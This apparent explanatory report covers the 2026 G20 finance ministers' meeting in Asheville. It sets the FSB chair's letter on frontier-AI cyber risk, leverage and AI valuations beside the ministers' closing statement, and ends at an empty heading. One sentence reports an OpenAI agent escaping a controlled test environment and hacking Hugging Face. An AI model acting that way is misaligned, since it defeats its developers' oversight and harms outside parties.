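# The G20 finance ministers' 2026 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, and the Financial Stability Board's warnings on AI

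## The G20 finance ministers, the Financial Stability Board and the Asheville meeting

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), had warned them in a two-page letter that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, raises cyber risk, and that leverage combined with high AI valuations could deepen a market fall. He also asked governments to support the safe release of such models. The meeting's closing statement mentions AI several times but contains no commitment on the release of frontier models.

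### The G20 Finance Track and its texts

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as an informal forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government joined in 2008, according to *G20 Finance and Sherpa Track*, a guide from the Indian research institute CEEW. The ministers continued to meet after the leaders' summits began. Their meetings, together with those of the central bank governors and both groups' deputies, now make up the Finance Track. The leaders' personal representatives run a separate Sherpa Track, which covers most other subjects.

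The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The presidency rotates every year, as the Bretton Woods Project's *G20 chair’s summary analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025) explains. The country that holds it sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. The United States took over from South Africa for 2026.

A G20 text records what ministers are willing to endorse publicly. It can also assign work to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the FSB, and people at home can cite it when a minister fails to act. It cannot oblige a parliament to pass a law or a regulator to write a rule, and no court or penalty enforces it. Even firm commitments are not always carried out in full. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025) reported that full, timely and consistent implementation of the G20's financial reforms was still incomplete,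 which left the system vulnerable to shocks. Ministers had agreed those reforms in far more detail than anything they have agreed on AI.

The weight of a closing text also depends on who has agreed to it. A communiqué requires the agreement of every member. If a member objects, the country chairing the meeting can issue a chair's statement instead, as the US did at Asheville. Brown (2026), in *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*, described this as the host's traditional fallback and noted that several G20 finance meetings since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had failed to produce a communiqué. South Africa's last finance meeting, in October 2025, ended with a chair's summary, so the lack of a communiqué at Asheville was not unusual.

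The US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) opens "We, the G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors", and a footnote records that all members present agreed to the text except China, which objected to four of its 17 paragraphs. The AI passages are all in the other 13, so every member present agreed to them, whereas a chair's statement can be little more than the host's own account of the discussion.

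### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999. G20 leaders called for a stronger successor in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. Under its current Charter, adopted in June 2012 (Financial Stability Board, 2012), the FSB looks for weak points in the global financial system, passes information between national authorities, and coordinates the bodies that write international standards, such as the Basel Committee for banks. It also checks whether its members have carried out what they agreed, but it does not supervise banks itself.

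The FSB's members are authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, together with European Union institutions, the IMF, the World Bank and the main standard-setting bodies. It makes decisions by consensus in a Plenary of central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers (or their close equivalents), so any one member can hold up a policy. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission hold the US seats, and China's finance ministry and central bank also have seats. The FSB chair's letters to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors therefore go largely to people whose own institutions are FSB members.

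The letters follow from the Charter's rule on accountability, under which the FSB reports periodically on its work to G20 ministers, governors and leaders. Bailey became chair on 1 July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *New FSB Chair sets out priorities*, 2025) and has written ahead of successive finance meetings since. The Plenary has to adopt the FSB's reports, standards and recommendations, but the Charter does not require this for a letter from the chair, who is the FSB's principal spokesperson. The August letter is therefore best read as Bailey's warning on the FSB's behalf, rather than a policy that 24 jurisdictions have agreed to.

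Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England, and some press coverage led with that title. But under the FSB's Charter, he owes his duty as chair only to the FSB and its members, so the letter does not set out British or Bank of England policy.

The FSB has no power to make its members act. Members commit under the Charter to implement international financial standards and undergo peer reviews, but the Charter also states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The *FSB Articles of Association* contain a similar clause on the FSB's policy work and decisions. Lawyers at the IMF, itself a member, read the clause literally. In a paper on joining, they proposed that the Fund would carry out an FSB decision only as far as the Fund's own legal framework allowed. The FSB relies on peer pressure and publicity, which are sometimes effective because finance ministries dislike published findings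 that they have fallen behind.

The FSB's mandate also limits what it can do about AI. It covers financial policy, while legislatures and other ministries mostly set the rules on when a company may release a powerful model. In its press release on the letter, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", and Bailey had to ask governments for anything beyond that.

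### The terms of the warning

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. In its press release, the Financial Stability Board pointed to these models' growing autonomy and problem-solving ability, and to their "threat capabilities".

Cyber risk is the chance that attacks on computer systems, or failures of them, cause losses or stop services. It includes accidents, such as a faulty software update that shuts down a payment system. A critical third-party provider is an outside company, such as a cloud provider, on which many financial firms depend. If one goes down, dozens of banks may lose a service at once, even if none of them has been hacked.

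Leverage means using borrowing or derivatives to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. Suppose an investor puts up $50, borrows $50 and buys $100 of shares. A 10% fall in the shares costs $10, which is a fifth of the investor's own money. The lender may now ask for more collateral, and an investor who has none to spare must sell, which pushes the price down further for everyone else. Officials speak of a disorderly correction when prices fall fast enough to force such sales and spread losses from one market to another.

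### The American agenda and the people in the room

The US government limited its involvement in the G20 in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent skipped the finance meeting in Durban that July, his second absence of the year. StratNews Global's *US Plans 'Back To Basics' Overhaul Of G20* reported that Washington meant to return the group to its financial core once it took the chair. In the US Treasury's *Secretary Bessent Announces 2026 G20 Finance Track Agenda*, published on 19 February 2026, Bessent listed pro-growth policy and looser financial regulation, global imbalances (large and lasting trade surpluses and deficits), sovereign debt, digital assets, cross-border payments and fraud, and financial literacy, but not AI.

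Bessent hosted the Asheville meeting with Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve. His opening remarks, covered in Fox Business' *Bessent urges G20 to 'get back to the basics'*, were mostly about deregulation. He told the other ministers that US agencies had removed 129 regulations for each new one over the past year, and offered this as a model. Given that agenda, a request that governments take on the new task of overseeing the release of AI models was likely to meet resistance.

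US officials also involved business more directly than the Finance Track had before. About 20 executives were expected to take part, including some from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, 3M, Eli Lilly, Deere and Medtronic, according to IANS's *Finance chiefs descend on Asheville for G20* (2026). None of those six companies develops frontier AI models. The US government discussed AI mainly with the G20's innovation ministers, whose meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, opened on 1 September.

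The guest list caused more argument than the agenda. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026), a review from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, reports that Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, came for the first time since the 2022 invasion and that European officials refused to be photographed with him. It also reports that the US invited Poland, which is not a G20 member, and excluded South Africa, a member. IANS had listed South Africa among the expected participants on the morning the meeting opened. Kirton wrote two days after it closed, and his version better fits Bessent's statement that 19 "countries" had agreed, which is the number left when South Africa and China are subtracted from the 21 members. The other guests were the Netherlands, Singapore, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Five international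 bodies, including the FSB, also attended.

Nearly 300 journalists also came, though the US hosts refused accreditation to US-based reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* and to several Bloomberg correspondents.

The ministers met in the sixth month of an energy shock. The US and Israel had begun attacks on Iran in late February, and higher energy prices had fed into inflation and borrowing costs. Lawder (2026), in *US-hosted G20 finance meeting to target growth, imbalances, Iran sanctions*, reported that Bessent planned to raise the sanctions campaign against Iran in every one of his bilateral meetings. Bond markets fell during the meeting. On the second day, the yield on Japan's ten-year government bond reached 3% for the first time since 1996, according to AsiaOne's *G20 finance chiefs except China back action on distorted trade* (2026). Outlook Business' *Bessent's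 Big G20 Challenge* noted that US public debt had passed $40 trillion and that yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were at their highest in nearly two decades. Bailey's letter also covered the war and the bond market, and ministers short of time could reasonably have put those subjects ahead of AI.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

The Asheville meeting, often called the "September" meeting, opened on Monday 31 August and ended the next day. The FSB files Bailey's letter to the ministers under August. The date matters because he wrote to them again in October.

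- **16 April.** Ministers and governors held their first meeting of the US presidency, in Washington. It too ended without a communiqué, and the Treasury released the US Treasury's *Chair’s Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026) on 20 April. In his letter for that meeting, which Mondo Visione's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) summarised, Bailey picked out three areas for closer monitoring: sovereign bond markets, asset valuations and private credit. Frontier AI was not one of them.
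- **10 June.** The FSB opened a consultation on 12 proposed practices for financial firms that adopt AI, the Sound Practices report, as covered in Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).
- **28 August.** Bailey sent the Asheville letter.
- **29–30 August.** Finance and central bank deputies met in Asheville to prepare the ministers' meeting.
- **31 August.** The FSB published the letter, and the ministers' meeting opened.
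- **1 September.** The meeting closed with the chair's statement.
- **12 October.** The FSB published Bailey's next letter, which introduced a set of reports that the US presidency had requested. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, listed the final Sound Practices report among them.
- **15 October.** Ministers and governors held their third meeting of the year, in Bangkok. On the same day the FSB published the final Sound Practices report. Its 12 practices are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) made clear.
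- **14–15 December.** President Donald Trump is due to host the G20 leaders' summit at Trump National Doral in Miami.

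## What Bailey's letter warned of and asked for

Bailey began his two-page letter with the economy, went on to debt and share prices, and gave most of the remaining space to frontier AI and cyberattacks. He cited no data of his own for either warning, so ministers had to rely on his judgement, though he heads a central bank that supervises banks and sees information that outside analysts do not. The letter is therefore good evidence of what worried the FSB's chair in late August 2026, but weak evidence of how likely or how large the losses would be. An official like him also has more to lose from failing to mention a crisis than from a warning that comes to nothing. Many news outlets repeated his claims on 31 August, but the letter was their only source for them.

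### Leverage and AI valuations

Bailey wrote that the financial system had so far absorbed the shock of the war in the Middle East, but that energy prices were still feeding inflation, financing costs had risen and several markets had become volatile again. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), he listed the weak points that a further shock could expose. Governments were issuing large amounts of debt at shorter maturities, so they must refinance it more often, and some investors in that debt were using more leverage. In private credit, where investment funds rather than banks lend to companies, he pointed to close ties with the rest of the financial system, a lack of transparency and liquidity mismatches, which occur when investors can ask for their money back sooner than a fund can sell its loans. He also described some asset prices as stretched,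 especially those of AI-related investments.

Ministers had heard most of this before. The newer concern, as Seers noted in a Reuters report, was the growing use of leverage in equity markets. Bailey named leveraged ETFs, momentum-driven strategies and hedge funds. Richter quoted this part of the letter at length in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*.

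A leveraged ETF is an exchange-traded fund built to return a fixed multiple of an index's daily change. A fund that targets double the daily change and holds $100 million of investors' money needs $200 million of exposure to the index, which it usually gets through derivatives. If the index falls 5%, the fund loses $10 million. That leaves $90 million of investors' money and $190 million of exposure, so the fund has to sell $10 million of exposure to get back to double. If the index instead rises 5%, the fund has to buy $10 million. It therefore buys after prices rise and sells after they fall, whatever its managers think the shares are worth.

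Investors who follow momentum strategies similarly choose to buy what has been going up and sell what has been going down. Bailey called these strategies "correlated", since many investors act on the same signals and so tend to sell together. He was concerned that some hedge funds that borrow to buy shares also hold government bonds. A fund that loses money on shares may have to sell bonds to repay its lenders, spreading the fall to the bond market.

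Bailey's main point was that leverage was interacting with high valuations and market concentration. The issue was "not simply that investors are borrowing more", he wrote. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) also quoted this passage. In a concentrated market, a few companies make up a large share of an index, so trouble at one or two of them moves the whole index and every fund that tracks it. He singled out the growing cross-investment between AI companies and "hyper scalers", the largest cloud providers. If a cloud provider buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on renting the provider's computers, the provider's revenue and the value of its stake both depend on the developer doing well. Shares in the two companies may then fall together, even if they look like separate investments.

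From this Bailey concluded that "a large shock or combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities". By his reasoning, bad news from one large AI developer could bring down the shares of the cloud providers tied to it and the main indices with them. Leveraged ETFs would have to sell, momentum investors would follow, and hedge funds short of cash would sell government bonds into a market already strained by heavy issuance. He did not predict that this would happen, and he gave no date or probability.

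Leveraged ETFs have to sell after a fall because of how they work, so that part of Bailey's argument needs no data. But whether such sales matter for the whole market depends on how large the funds are, and he gave no figure. The closest he came to evidence was a remark that leverage can intensify declines, "as recent weeks have demonstrated". In July, the Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026) had described holdings of leveraged equity ETFs as still small compared with those of ordinary ones, but large enough to amplify price moves. Four days after the FSB published the letter, Glow (2026) asked in *Friday Facts*, an analyst's column from the data company LSEG, whether leveraged ETFs were a real risk at all.

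### Cyber risk from frontier AI

Bailey's market warning concerns how much investors have paid for AI, while his cyber warning concerns what the models can do. He described the models as increasingly autonomous and good at solving problems, and called their effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He wrote that frontier AI "may have the ability materially to alter the speed ..." of that risk.

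Autonomy is important because an attack has many steps. Someone has to find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it, get into the network and move through it to something valuable. When skilled people do this by hand, their time limits how many attacks they can run. A model that can do much of the work unaided shortens the time between finding a flaw and using it (speed), lets an attacker go after many targets at once (scale), and reduces the money and skill needed (economics). A small bank that was never worth a skilled attacker's time might become a worthwhile target.

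Bailey also warned that firms depend on each other, so an attacker who breaks into a critical third-party provider may reach or disable many of them at once. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* quoted his list of the routes by which disruption can spread between countries: "common technology providers, shared infrastructure, and cross-border financial activity".

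An incident of this kind threatens financial stability when people stop trusting institutions that nobody has attacked. If several banks cannot process payments or confirm balances, customers of other banks may wonder whether theirs is next and withdraw money. Bailey wrote only that cyber risk "could undermine market confidence system-wide". Richter connected this to the first warning, arguing that only confidence kept asset prices so high and that losing it could set off the disorderly correction.

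National rules offer limited protection because the risks Bailey described "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He also argued that differences in countries' laws, cyber skills and capacity to recover could themselves become a source of vulnerability (Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). A country with strong defences can still suffer from an attack that begins in a country with weak ones.

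Bailey acknowledged that frontier AI also offers "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). A bank can use a model to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does. But each flaw needs a patch, and patching is slow because engineers have to write the patch and then test it, which has traditionally involved a lot of manual work (SiliconANGLE, *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks*, 2026). If they rush, the patch itself may bring down a payment system, even if no attacker succeeds. Bailey told firms and authorities to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and warned that this could cause operational problems if testing and recovery did not adapt.

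Bailey's claims were more cautious than some of the coverage. Central Banking's headline, *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, goes well beyond his wording, "may have the ability". He referred twice to "recent developments" without naming any, and Fitzgerald pointed out that Bailey did not directly address the best-known one, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident bears on whether developers can control their models, but the target was not a financial firm.

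### The requests and their addressees

Bailey wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors, but several of his requests were directed at firms, which the recipients could influence only through regulation or persuasion.

| Addressee | Request |
|---|---|
| Governments | Treat as a priority "appropriate steps" to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of frontier models worldwide |
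| Financial firms, market infrastructures and technology providers | Strengthen vulnerability management, response and recovery; prepare for disruption at several firms, or at a shared provider, at the same time |
| Financial firms and their providers | Be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal"; make critical third-party providers more resilient |
| Firms and financial authorities | Prepare for a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching |

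The request to governments was the broadest and least detailed. Bailey made it because, he said, many jurisdictions had no protocols for overseeing how companies build, release and deploy advanced models. He did not say which jurisdictions, or what a good protocol would contain. The phrase "appropriate steps" could cover anything from a licence that a developer must obtain before release to a voluntary test by a government institute. Ministers could have endorsed it without committing to much, but the US Treasury's closing statement contains no commitment on model release.

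Bailey gave the ministers an economic reason to act. He wrote that safe release "would benefit all sectors of the economy" and support growth as well as financial stability. This was a sensible argument for a meeting whose American hosts had made growth their first priority.

The words "on a global basis" made the request harder to meet. Seers reported that the US administration had tightly controlled the rollout of Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, and at one point had restricted it to US nationals. The US was therefore already managing the release of at least one model, but nationally rather than globally. Such a restriction keeps the model from foreign attackers but also stops foreign banks from using it to check their own systems. A global approach would have to settle who gets access for defence.

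Bailey made a more specific request of firms. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* quoted him asking financial institutions, market infrastructures (such as payment systems and clearing houses) and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Many recovery plans assume that one firm is in trouble and the rest of the system still works. If a shared cloud provider fails, a bank's backup may fail too, and so may the other banks that would normally help it.

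"Bare metal" means a machine with nothing installed, not even an operating system. A firm that can restore its systems from bare metal can wipe its computers and rebuild them from clean copies of its software and data, which it may need to do if it no longer trusts anything on the machines. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* compared this request with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' hard drives. Restoring the systems could then take years, and many customers might withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their account balances.

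British firms had already received similar instructions. In May the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, issued a joint statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The three institutions asked firms to be ready to fix vulnerabilities at scale, to consider automated defences that work as fast as AI-driven attacks, and to recover quickly from disruption.

Bailey promised little from the FSB itself beyond looking at what it could do within its mandate. The one concrete subject The Record reported was how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence. The FSB had already put its Sound Practices report out for consultation, and Basar covered the further work Bailey presented in October.

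### Changes from the October 2025 and April 2026 letters

Bailey's letter to ministers of 8 October 2025 was very different (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Most of it concerned cross-border payments, crypto-assets and reforms that members had agreed but not finished. He announced that the FSB would shift its focus from developing policy to monitoring whether members carried it out. A separate section on AI covered its adoption by financial firms. It mentioned cyber risks in a short list, between dependence on outside providers and problems with the governance of models. The remedy was better monitoring. The FSB submitted a report with indicators that authorities could use to follow AI adoption, and found that their monitoring was still at an early stage. Bailey warned that asset prices might be out of line with the economic outlook, but he did not connect this to AI or mention leverage.

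The war dominated Bailey's letter of 13 April 2026, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) published before that month's Washington meeting. AI appeared only as a sector with stretched valuations. Bailey wrote that AI companies had to finance very large investments with uncertain returns, and that the war could make this worse. He discussed leverage mainly in government bond markets, where a limited number of funds were following similar strategies in several countries. He called the danger of several weak points failing at once a "double or triple whammy". The August warning about shocks that trigger multiple vulnerabilities extends this idea to leveraged bets on shares and to the investments that AI companies and cloud providers make in each other.

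The April letter contains nothing on cyber risk, although Bailey discussed it that month at Columbia University. Anthropic had just unveiled Mythos, and he said the company "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*. Anthropic was later due to brief the FSB.

Much of the August analysis had already appeared in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, which described a narrow group of AI-related companies driving up share prices and a significant rise in hedge fund leverage in equity markets. The report also warned that frontier AI could alter the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, according to FIN.'s *UK Finance blogs on Frontier AI*. Bailey heads both the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, so the Bank's report does not independently confirm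 the August analysis.

Bailey had made no similar request about model release in either earlier letter to the finance ministers. In October 2025 he wanted financial authorities to watch how banks used AI, but ten months later he asked governments to manage how developers released frontier models.

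## What the ministers' statement says about AI

Ministers and governors named AI seven times in the Asheville statement, mostly as a source of growth. They referred once, in general terms, to its financial risks and once to its use by criminals. AI appears by name in paragraphs 5, 6, 7, 15 and 17, using the continuous count from 1 to 17 in the footnote on China's objections. The US Treasury's web page restarts the numbering under each heading.

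### The five AI paragraphs

Paragraph 5 comes closest to Bailey's concerns, though most of it is about export restrictions, fertilizer, public finances and exchange rates. Near the end, ministers "welcome the potential for investment in artificial intelligence, computing, and digital infrastructure" to raise productivity. In the same sentence, they recognise the importance of addressing risks, "including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks", but do not say what these risks are. Since the sentence begins with investment, they may have meant the dangers of an investment boom, such as overpriced shares or data-centre loans that borrowers cannot repay. They may equally have meant dangers from the technology itself, such as attacks on banks. The wording could cover both of Bailey's warnings, but it does not show that ministers had either in mind.

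The sentence ends with the importance of "leveraging AI-enabled innovation to strengthen cyber resilience". This is the statement's only use of the word "cyber", so ministers mentioned AI's effect on cyber security only as a help to defenders. Bailey had also acknowledged that benefit, but his letter was mainly about attacks.

Paragraph 6 is about monetary policy. As AI changes economies, central banks intend to distinguish growth in what an economy can produce from shifts in demand, which matters for interest rates. If AI lets companies produce 3% more with the same staff and equipment, the economy can grow by that much without pushing up prices. If output instead rises 3% because companies are spending heavily on data centres, those companies compete with everyone else for electricians, chips and power, and the central bank may have to raise rates. *Finance* (Kanth, 2026), a critical reading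 published by the Third World Network, cites an unnamed analyst who called the passage technologically naive because AI affects supply and demand at the same time. This does make the two effects hard to separate, but the central banks promised only to try.

The ministers are most enthusiastic about AI in paragraph 7. They "recognize that artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology", the economists' term for an invention, such as electricity, that spreads through most industries. They predict that economies which embrace its "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" will probably set the pace of global growth. They also list the "responsible embrace of AI" alongside affordable energy, good infrastructure and the rule of law as things that will help growth. They don't explain what a responsible developer or government would do. Earlier in the paragraph, they list "regulatory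 and administrative burdens" first among the obstacles to growth and report that they are cutting rules they consider too burdensome. Paragraph 7 doesn't rule out oversight of frontier models, but it offers no support for new rules on their release.

In paragraph 15, ministers support the FSB's work and affirm their commitment to "addressing potential financial sector vulnerabilities", again without naming any. They look forward to five pieces of FSB work, including the final version of the Sound Practices report. The paragraph mentions AI only in that report's title. The FSB had begun the report months earlier and would presumably have finished it without the ministers' encouragement. The report is addressed to firms that use AI, whereas Bailey's request to governments concerned the release of models by the companies that build them.

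The ministers describe a use of AI as a threat only in paragraph 17. They are "encouraged by" the renewed focus on the proceeds of fraud at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. They single out scam compounds, from which criminal groups run online fraud on a large scale, and the "exploitation of AI by fraudsters". Fraud had been on the American agenda since February. Fraudsters use AI to trick customers into sending money, whereas Bailey was concerned about attackers who use it to break into the systems of banks or their suppliers.

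### Verbs and commitments

The verbs in a G20 text show how much governments have taken on. Ministers "recognize" something when they accept that it is true or that it matters, and "welcome" it when they approve of it. They "look forward to" a report that they expect somebody else to finish, and "call on" or "ask" another body to act. When they "commit", they promise to act themselves. Even a commitment has no legal force, but the choice of verb still matters. In the G20's *Chair's Summary* (2025), from the October meeting in Washington, members "noted" a paper on AI and growth, "welcomed" three reports on AI in finance, and endorsed the FSB's recommendations on leverage.

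In the Asheville statement's passages on AI, the ministers use the words "welcome", "recognize", "look forward to" and "encouraged by". They write "we commit" three times in the statement, twice in paragraph 9, on working with the private sector and on helping small businesses, and once in paragraph 16, on regulatory frameworks that preserve financial stability and give digital finance a clear way to develop. A bank's use of AI might count as digital finance, but the rest of paragraph 16 is about digital assets and cross-border payments.

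Ministers did not ask the FSB for anything on frontier AI, although the FSB had just announced that it was considering what it could do. They did ask the IMF for more detailed scenarios on trade imbalances and called on the FATF to act on virtual assets.

On AI, the ministers only recognised that addressing the financial risks was important. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) put this more strongly, describing members as "stressing the need to manage" those risks. The ministers' statement does use the word "stress", but about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The stronger safeguards in CADE's headline mostly concern money laundering and other financial crime.

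For the G20 Research Group, Kirton counted 41 commitments in the statement. He found one on AI itself and another related to AI, together about 5% of the total, and "a third reference to AI elsewhere". By subject, 18 of the 41 commitments are on macroeconomic policy, six on financial regulation, five on labour, four on development, three on digitalisation, two on investment, and one each on crime, terrorism and weapons proliferation.

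Kirton counted three references to AI in the statement, which uses the name seven times. The numbers differ mainly because he was counting commitments, which leaves out sentences that only describe or predict, such as the one that calls AI a general-purpose technology. Two of the seven uses are also in a single sentence of paragraph 5. Even so, "a third reference" is too low a count of the references, since AI appears by name in six sentences.

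Kirton did not list the sentences he counted, but he described the paragraph on crime and terrorism, which must be paragraph 17, as containing a commitment on "digital AI". In the only sentence about AI there, ministers are "encouraged by" the FATF's work. If he counted that as a commitment, his threshold was low, and a stricter reader could reasonably conclude that ministers made no commitment on AI.

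### The letter's requests and the nearest wording

The table sets each of Bailey's main warnings and requests beside the closest wording in the statement, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Bailey's letter | Nearest wording in the statement | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should, as a priority, support the safe release and deployment of frontier models worldwide | Economies that embrace AI's "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" will probably lead growth (7) | Weak: a forecast, with nothing on release |
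| Frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk | The importance of addressing "potential financial sector" risks (5) | Weak: no mention of attacks |
| AI can strengthen cyber defence | "AI-enabled innovation to strengthen cyber resilience" (5) | Close |
| Firms should improve vulnerability management and be able to recover from "bare metal" | The same phrase on cyber resilience (5) | Partial: a similar aim, but no measures |
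| Firms and authorities should prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching | None | None |
| Critical third-party providers should be more resilient, and firms should prepare for simultaneous disruption | "resilience and efficiency of our financial systems" (15) | Weak: no mention of providers |
| Prices of AI-related investments are stretched | Welcome for the potential of AI investment, with a mention of financial sector risks (5) | Weak: mostly the opposite emphasis |
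| Leverage in equity markets could amplify a fall | "addressing potential financial sector vulnerabilities" (15) | Weak: no mention of leverage |
| Markets are vulnerable to a disorderly correction | "potential risks of disorderly adjustment" (10) | Similar words about trade imbalances, which China rejected |
| Government bond markets are fragile | Fiscal policies will "safeguard fiscal sustainability and rebuild buffers" (5) | Partial: covers budgets, not leveraged bond investors |
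| Private credit is opaque and closely tied to the rest of the system | "addressing potential financial sector vulnerabilities" (15) | Weak: no mention of private credit |

The only close match is on AI as a defence, which is also the only point in the list that is neither a warning nor a request. Most of the other matches rely on phrases so general that they would fit almost any letter from an FSB chair.

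The ministers used almost none of the letter's vocabulary. They used "frontiers" once, in "the frontiers of global prosperity", and "leveraging" once, to mean making use of AI. They did not mention valuations, equity markets, hedge funds, cloud companies or third-party providers. They referred to models only in discussing a data model for payments and "partnership models" for working with business.

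Some of these gaps matter more than others. The ministers had a fair reason to leave out the release of AI models, which is mostly outside their remit, but no such reason to leave out leverage or the outside companies on which banks rely. The Record quoted Bailey's concern about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", a problem that financial authorities routinely deal with. The statement could have asked those authorities to check how banks would cope with the loss of a large cloud provider, which is well within the Finance Track's remit.

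The statement does not mention the letter either, but this is not a snub, since G20 texts tend to mention the FSB's reports rather than letters from its chair. South Africa attached a long list of reports and documents received to its October 2025 summary. The list included several from the FSB, but not the letter Bailey had sent to the same ministers that month.

Kanth pointed out that the statement omits job losses and public concern about the effects of AI data centres, neither of which has to do with Bailey. The ministers discussed labour shortages at some length in paragraph 7 but did not connect labour to AI.

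### China's objections

China rejected paragraphs 4, 10, 11 and 13, none of which mentions AI.

- **Paragraph 4** covers the world economy, supply chains for energy, food, fertilizer and critical minerals, and free navigation "through the Strait of Hormuz and worldwide". Kirton, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that China opposed any mention of critical minerals. It also opposed the navigation wording, which he linked to the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.
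- **Paragraph 10** concerns trade imbalances. It calls on countries to "eliminate non-market policies and practices" that make imbalances worse, and on those with large surpluses to remove distortions that hold down consumption at home.
- **Paragraph 11** asks the IMF and the OECD, a research and policy body made up mostly of rich countries, for better data on imbalances, including on non-market policies.
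- **Paragraph 13** covers the Common Framework, the G20's procedure for restructuring poorer countries' debts, many of which are owed to China. It calls for "joint action and fair burden sharing" among creditors.

The Straits Times' *China-US spat at G-20 largely came down to dispute over one phrase* (2026) reported that most of the disagreement was about the term "non-market". Chinese officials saw it as a veiled attack on the country's state-owned companies and offered softer wording, which the US did not accept. China Daily's *China opposes using G20 to hype so-called 'economic imbalances'* (2026) carried the commerce ministry's public objection. Kirton, however, called China's objections "extensive". The text partly supports both accounts. The term "non-market" appears in paragraphs 10 and 11, so it can explain half of the rejected paragraphs, but it does not appear in the ones on shipping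 and debt.

China thus went through the text paragraph by paragraph and refused what it disliked, which gives its acceptance of the AI passages some weight. It might have objected to paragraph 5, where ministers urge countries to "avoid unnecessary export restrictions". Kanth read this as aimed at China without naming it, and complained that ministers were silent about American restrictions on sales of advanced chips. But the wording could apply to either country, and China accepted it, along with the AI sentence a few lines later.

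South Africa was absent, so 20 of the G20's 21 members agreed to the AI wording. The US and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, both accepted that AI may pose risks to the financial sector that need attention. The two rarely agree on anything about AI risk, but they probably found this easy because it required nothing of them.

### Earlier G20 finance texts

Ministers wrote much more about AI at Asheville than in their three previous closing texts. The G20's *Communiqué* (2025), from Durban that July, does not mention AI, and a media statement from the G20 (2025) described it as "consented to by all members". The closest the communiqué comes is referring to the FATF's work on "emerging technologies", with crypto-assets as the examples, and to "new and innovative technologies" that might improve access to financial services.

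By October 2025, the text mentioned AI. In the G20 summary of that month's meeting, members welcomed reports on AI in finance from the FSB, the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The summary describes all three as being about the financial sector's adoption of AI, but their titles show that the FSB's report also covered "related vulnerabilities" and that the other two dealt with how public authorities could use AI for policy and supervision. Members also noted a South African paper on AI, productivity, ageing and migration, and agreed that the effects on the labour market and the wider economy "warrant continued attention".

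The US Treasury's statement after the April 2026 meeting did not mention AI. It was a single paragraph about the Middle East conflict, food and fertilizer. Most of its sentences begin "Many members", so it does not claim general agreement. The statement shows that the hosts wanted a short text on one subject, and it is a poor guide to what ministers thought about AI that month.

Of these four texts, the Asheville statement is the first in which G20 finance ministers connected AI with risks to the financial sector in their own words, and the first in which they mentioned fraudsters' use of AI. But most of what they added was about growth and investment, and they did not repeat the link they had made in October between AI and the labour market.

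Ministers wrote less about leverage than they had a year earlier. At Durban they endorsed the FSB's new recommendations on leverage among non-bank financial firms, including hedge funds, and encouraged countries to implement them. They endorsed them again in October. The Asheville statement does not mention the recommendations, although Bailey had just warned about hedge funds' growing use of leverage in equity markets. Ministers tend to comment on new documents, and the recommendations were new in 2025, so the omission does not necessarily mean that they had lost interest. Still, they could easily have responded to his warning with a sentence renewing their support.

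### Whether any wording came from the letter

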